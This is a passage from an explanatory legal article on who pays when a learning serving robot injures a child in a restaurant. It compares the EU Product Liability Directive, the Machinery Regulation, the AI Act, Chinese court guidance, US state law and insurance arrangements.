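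A restaurant that only uses a robot isn't on the list of liable companies, so the family has to claim against it under national law, usually by showing that it was careless. The European Commission proposed separate EU rules to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### When the danger develops after the sale

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The circumstances a court must consider include the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after it reaches the market.

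The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, go further and state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Recitals guide courts but don't create duties by themselves. Izquierdo Grau, a law lecturer in Barcelona, writes in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (2026) that the directive gives the matter limited attention. A court will still have to decide how much change guests should expect from a robot that learns.

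Manufacturers can still defend themselves against liability for some defects by arguing that the robot was safe on delivery, for example when its wheels wore out because nobody maintained them. They lose this defence when the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of a necessary safety update or a substantial modification, as long as this was within their control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. The manufacturer of the restaurant's robot might argue that the machine learned the route past the play corner months after delivery, but that defence should fail because the manufacturer can still send the robot new software.

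The article that removes this defence doesn't mention learning, so it's arguable whether a learned route is "software". A recital supports the family too, because it includes machine-learning algorithms in the software for which manufacturers stay liable. The family also has a simpler argument, because the manufacturer had already set the 50% limit for stopping when the robot was delivered.

The manufacturer could also argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For a product that stays under the manufacturer's control, that time includes the period after sale. This defence looks weak in the play corner case, since anyone who listed the robot's six possible routes could have seen that one led past children.

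The family can't prove its case just by pointing out that the manufacturer has since lowered the limit to 30%. A later improvement doesn't by itself make the earlier version defective. This rule seems sensible, because otherwise a manufacturer might hesitate to fix a fault for fear of creating evidence against itself.

### When the restaurant becomes the manufacturer

A business that alters a robot can take on the manufacturer's liability. This happens if it makes a substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies the robot or puts it into service. For machines, the meaning of "substantial" comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. The change can be physical or digital, but it must meet all of these conditions:

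- The manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes new guards or protective devices necessary, and these require changes to the safety control system, or it calls for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

If the restaurant bolts a fifth tray on top of the robot and the robot now tips over when it brakes, the change is probably substantial. Switching on the nightly learning is not a substantial change, because the manufacturer built that function and planned for its use. Paying an outside programmer to remove the speed limit is harder to classify. It increases the risk, but whether it is substantial depends on what new protection the faster robot needs.

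The directive also leaves some doubt about whether it covers a restaurant that modifies its own robot and keeps using it. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product that wasn't previously on the market, so a court would have to treat the altered robot as a new product for the restaurant to be covered. The recitals support that reading. Under the recitals, continuous learning can also be a substantial modification by itself. This matters for old robots because a substantial modification restarts the ten-year limit on claims.

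Even then, a business that modified a robot isn't liable for a defect if it proves that the defect was in a part it didn't affect. The restaurant would have to prove that the fifth tray had nothing to do with the robot mistaking a child for a chair.

### Getting the evidence

The injured person normally has to prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Most families would find this nearly impossible without the robot's records. Under the directive, a family that shows the court its claim is plausible can ask for an order requiring the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a file of unexplained decision codes might not be enough.

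The court must then presume some facts in the family's favour, unless the manufacturer disproves them.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The robot was defective |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use | The robot was defective |
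| The robot was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The presumption for withheld evidence may not apply if the robot never made a log, because manufacturers only have to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A manufacturer that recorded nothing could therefore be better placed at this stage than one that kept good records and refused to hand them over. The family would have to use the last presumption instead, and show from video and witnesses that a defect was likely.

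The restaurant may hold the best evidence even when the family sues only the manufacturer. The disclosure rule covers only the two sides in the case, so to get the security video, the family would need the restaurant's help or a national rule on evidence from third parties. A restaurant with its own copy of the log can help the family and defend itself if the manufacturer blames its staff.

### The Chaozhou accident as a claim against the manufacturer

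Suppose the Chaozhou accident had happened in an EU country that had adopted the new rules, with a robot supplied in February 2027. The family could have claimed against the manufacturer as well as the restaurant. The claim would go roughly like this:

1. The child has suffered a physical injury, so the directive applies. Medical costs count, and so does pain if national law compensates for it.
2. The family argues that people are entitled to expect a serving robot to cope with children, since restaurants foreseeably have children in them.
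3. It shows the court the video and the medical report, and asks for the robot's log, its software version and its stopping tests.
4. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If it complies but the records are too technical to settle the question, the family asks for the presumption based on excessive difficulty and has to show that a defect was likely.
5. If the family establishes that the robot was defective because it didn't detect or stop for children, the court presumes that this defect caused the fall, because a knocked-over child is a typical result.
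6. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions or try to prove one of its defences.

The result depends mostly on whether a properly working robot would have stopped. If the robot travels at 0.8 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows at 1.6 metres per second squared, it would stop in 0.7 seconds. If the child comes into view three metres away, running towards the robot at two metres per second, they would still be more than a metre apart when it stopped. The child might still run into the robot, but the robot would already be stationary.

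If the child appears from behind a table only one metre away, the child and the robot collide after about 0.37 seconds, when the robot is still moving at roughly half a metre per second. Better detection would not have prevented that collision. The family would have to argue instead that the robot was too fast for narrow aisles, or too hard at the height of a small child's face.

The public facts don't include the distance, the speed or whether the robot braked. The Chinese court could decide the case against the restaurant without these facts because it asked whether the restaurant had taken proper care. A defect claim would have needed them, or a presumption in their place.

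### Would a parent's carelessness reduce the award?

In Chaozhou, the restaurant had to bear only half of the loss, partly because the guardian was careless. A claim against the manufacturer under the EU directive would probably end differently, though this is an interpretation of the text and a court could disagree.

Article 13 allows a court to reduce compensation if the victim, or "any person for whom the injured person is responsible", was partly to blame. The injured person here is a three-year-old, who isn't responsible for his mother. Her carelessness therefore seems to be the act or omission of a third party, which under the same article doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The restaurant's missing signs wouldn't reduce it either.

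Suppose the child's loss is 10,000. If the restaurant is liable for half, as in Chaozhou, it pays 5,000 and the family bears the rest. If the robot was defective, the manufacturer owes the child all 10,000. The child can't collect twice, so if the restaurant has already paid its 5,000, the manufacturer pays the other 5,000.

Two things could weaken this result. The child's own fault can still count, though many legal systems don't hold children this young at fault at all. In Germany, for example, children under seven generally aren't liable for harm they cause. A court used to national rules that treat a guardian's carelessness as the child's own might also apply them here. Such rules shouldn't apply to this claim, because the directive doesn't allow countries to give injured people less protection than it does.

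The manufacturer may also be able to pay the child and then seek a contribution from the mother, because the directive leaves that question to national law. The child would still receive the full award, but the household could lose part of that money through the mother's contribution. If the robot wasn't defective, the family has only its claim against the restaurant, which national law may reduce because of the mother's carelessness.

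### What a robot may learn and must record

The Product Liability Directive applies after somebody has been hurt. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before a company may sell it in the EU. Its definition of machinery, an assembly with a drive system and moving parts joined for a specific purpose, is broad enough to include a serving robot. A robot that reaches the market between 9 December 2026 and 19 January 2027 would fall under the new liability rules but the old machinery rules.

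Annex III of the regulation contains the technical requirements. Section 1.2.1, on control systems, bears directly on the nightly learning:

- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor the people working with it may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes through learning, must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
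- People must be able to correct such a machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Where software performs a safety function in such a machine, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions. These records have to last for one year.
- A log of interventions and of safety software versions installed after the sale has to cover five years from each installation.

These requirements would clearly stop the robot from raising its own top speed. They may not have kept it away from the play corner, because that aisle was on its map and therefore within its movement space. The parents could argue that the learned preference for the aisle was a rule that could lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer could reply that the safety function was the same in every aisle. The parents' reading fits the purpose of the requirements better, but a cautious restaurant will close the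 aisle rather than wait for a court to decide.

If the parents are right, their compensation claim is also stronger, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that the robot was defective. A missing record would probably not create that presumption, since the rule must be intended to prevent the harm that occurred, and the records are meant to show authorities that the machine complies.

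Where relevant, Section 1.1.6 requires a self-evolving machine to respond to people appropriately and to communicate to "operators", in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. In Annex III, "operators" are people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. Waiters who load the robot and send it to a table seem to qualify, but a diner in its path doesn't.

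The regulation separately protects bystanders from physical danger as "exposed persons", meaning anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, including a child in the aisle. The robot must therefore be safe around the child, but section 1.1.6 does not require it to tell him where it is going. A restaurant should still extend the explanations to guests, since they are the people most likely to step into the robot's path.

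Bystanders also have no right under the regulation to see the records. The rules for safety authorities and for courts differ in almost every respect:

| | Records under the Machinery Regulation | Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | A national authority, with reasons | An injured person with a plausible claim, through a court |
| For what purpose | To check that the machine meets the safety requirements | To prove the claim |
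| What they can get | Safety decisions and the log of software versions and interventions | Any relevant evidence the manufacturer has, if the request is proportionate |
| For how long | One year for decisions, five for versions | Three years to start a claim, usually within ten years of the sale |

The regulation requires these records "exclusively" to show that the machine complies. That word probably limits the purpose of the recording duty and doesn't stop a court from ordering disclosure of existing data, though a manufacturer might argue that it keeps the records out of a compensation case.

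The family could sue in time and still find that the best evidence had been lawfully discarded. If the robot hurts a child on 5 March 2027, the manufacturer may no longer have to keep the decision data after 5 March 2028. The family usually has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The parents should ask both companies in writing to preserve the records within days of an accident, and the restaurant should do so without waiting to be asked.

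### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use and risk, and only some of its duties apply to service robots. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a restaurant's robot cannot legally use its cameras to score how cheerful the waiters look.

Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It usually is obvious with a robot that looks like a wheeled cabinet, but it may not be if the same company's software answers the restaurant's telephone in a human voice.

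The Act's most demanding duties, which include risk management, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. AI inside a product is high-risk if it serves as a safety component and product law requires an outside body to check the product. The Machinery Regulation requires such a check for safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. That could include a person-detection system that keeps learning, but not software that learns delivery routes if a separate, fixed system stops the robot.

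Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products to 2 August 2028. They also seem to move most AI safety requirements for machinery from the Act to the Machinery Regulation, so the restaurant should ask the manufacturer to state in writing which rules the robot complies with.

The Act also classes some uses of AI as high-risk whatever the product, including allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour, or monitoring and evaluating their performance. The amendments postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027. A serving robot that only carries plates isn't affected, but one whose app ranks waiters by how quickly they unload it might be. The restaurant could then have its own duties, such as assigning a trained person to oversee the system and telling staff about it.

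### China

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion to guide courts in AI disputes. According to the court's announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), China doesn't yet have a dedicated AI law, so the opinion applies existing law to new cases. The opinion's third article makes fault the basis of liability unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what its developer or provider did, and technically could have done, to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control the result.

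The last of these factors gives a restaurant a reason to learn what the robot can change by itself. A manager who didn't know that the robot altered its routes was less able to foresee the accident, but a court might ask why she hadn't found out.

Defective products are one of the exceptions. The opinion's ninth article confirms that producers and sellers of defective AI products bear product liability, and the Civil Code lets an injured person claim from either. The code also requires businesses open to the public to protect people's safety, the duty at issue in Chaozhou. If somebody else causes the harm, that person is liable first, and a business that failed in its duty bears a supplementary share. 人民日报 describes a June 2026 accident in Wuhan where this rule could apply. A robot dog hit a two-year-old girl in the forehead, and her family said another child had been controlling it.

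A robot that burns somebody counts as a product more easily than a chatbot does, because it is a physical object that a company made and sold. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court treated an AI system's false statements as part of a service, not as a product. If a robot gives a guest false information about nuts in a dish, its manufacturer might try to argue that the words were a service too, even though the guest relied on them to decide whether to eat the food the robot brought.

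Zheng Fei, a law professor in Beijing, told the People's Daily that victims in China also find it hard to show cause and fault because companies hold the operating logs and core technical data. Article 17 of the opinion lets people ask the court to collect evidence that they can't collect themselves for objective reasons, and the court can also act on its own initiative when necessary. Zheng suggests also exploring a reasonable adjustment to the burden of proof in highly technical cases.

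The rule for cars is more specific. 央视新闻's *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, reports that courts may require manufacturers, sellers or operators to provide true and complete records of automated or assisted driving if those records are needed to establish the cause of a road accident. This rule doesn't cover serving robots, so a family like the one in Chaozhou would have to use the general rule, which doesn't include the EU's automatic presumption of a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

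Many disputes never reach judgment. 胡 (2026), in *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？*, describes a robot demonstration at a science museum in Xiangyang in November 2025, where a kick hit a five-year-old girl on the upper lip. The museum, the company running the demonstration and the worker controlling the robot were all involved, and reaching a settlement took more than nine months. Its terms are private. In another case, in March 2026, a robot performing martial arts struck a boy who had crossed a safety line at a shopping centre in Linyi. Staff had put up the line and given repeated warnings, but a representative of the rental company said the robot couldn't break off its routine in time once it had received the command. A stop button that works mid-movement would help more there than better warnings.

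### The United States

The United States has no single federal law on compensation for injuries from service robots. State law decides most claims and generally offers the same two routes, a negligence claim against the restaurant and a product liability claim against the manufacturer or seller. To prove a design defect, the family often has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. A lid on the soup bowl would be an obvious alternative in the Pocheon accident.

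The law on AI itself is less settled. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes competing views on whether and how liability standards should apply to AI tools. Lawsuits over chatbots and generated images may decide whether software alone counts as a product. That question matters less for a robot because an injured person's family can claim that the whole machine was defective.

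American families can get evidence more easily than families in many other countries. Before trial, each side can usually demand relevant documents and data from the other and question witnesses under oath. Each side can also require outsiders to produce evidence, so a family suing only the manufacturer could get the restaurant's video. But US law has no general equivalent of the EU's presumptions for technically complex products, and expert witnesses are expensive. For a small cut, the cost of proving a software defect could easily exceed the compensation.

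Most states don't treat a parent's carelessness as the child's own, but it can still reduce what the child receives, depending on how the state divides liability. Suppose a jury sets the child's loss at $40,000 and assigns 40% of the fault to the manufacturer, 30% to the restaurant and 30% to the parent. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the two companies pay $28,000 between them. In a state where the child can collect the full amount from either company, the child receives $40,000.

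### Insurance

Most families will first discuss money with an insurer, as in Pocheon. Insurance can pay a claim even if the manufacturer has closed, and it can save a small restaurant from ruin. But it can't settle a criminal complaint, because the authorities have to decide whether a person committed an offence.

Rules on compulsory insurance vary. Florida, for example, requires companies that own and operate pavement delivery robots to carry at least $100,000 of general liability cover. That might pay for a broken wrist but not for a lifelong disability. A restaurant shouldn't assume that its ordinary policy covers an indoor robot just because it covers a guest who slips on a wet floor. Before the robot arrives, the manager should get written answers from the insurer to these questions:

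- Does the policy cover injuries caused by a mobile robot, including one that the restaurant leases?
- Does the insurer know that the robot's behaviour changes every night? If the restaurant leaves out an important fact, the insurer may later refuse to pay.
- Does the lease make the restaurant responsible for the manufacturer's mistakes, and would the policy cover that promise?
- May the restaurant pay a family's immediate costs without asking first?

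The last question affects the plan for the restaurant to pay straight away and recover the manufacturer's share later. Many liability policies forbid the insured business to admit liability or make payments without the insurer's consent. If the manager gives the parents 3,000 for treatment on Saturday morning, the insurer may refuse to reimburse it and may have grounds to dispute the rest of the claim. She should agree in advance with the insurer on a sum she can pay without admitting fault.

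If the policy's excess, the part of each claim that the restaurant pays itself, is 2,500, the insurer would contribute only 500 towards those first costs. That may be acceptable, because the policy is mainly meant to cover the rare injury that costs 300,000.

An insurer that has paid the family may be able to recover the money from the manufacturer, because the European Union directive allows claims by anyone who has legally taken over the injured person's rights. The insurer would need the same log, software version and video as the family, but it has more money for experts. It also has a reason to ask for good records before setting the premium, which could persuade a manufacturer to provide them when a single restaurant's request has failed.
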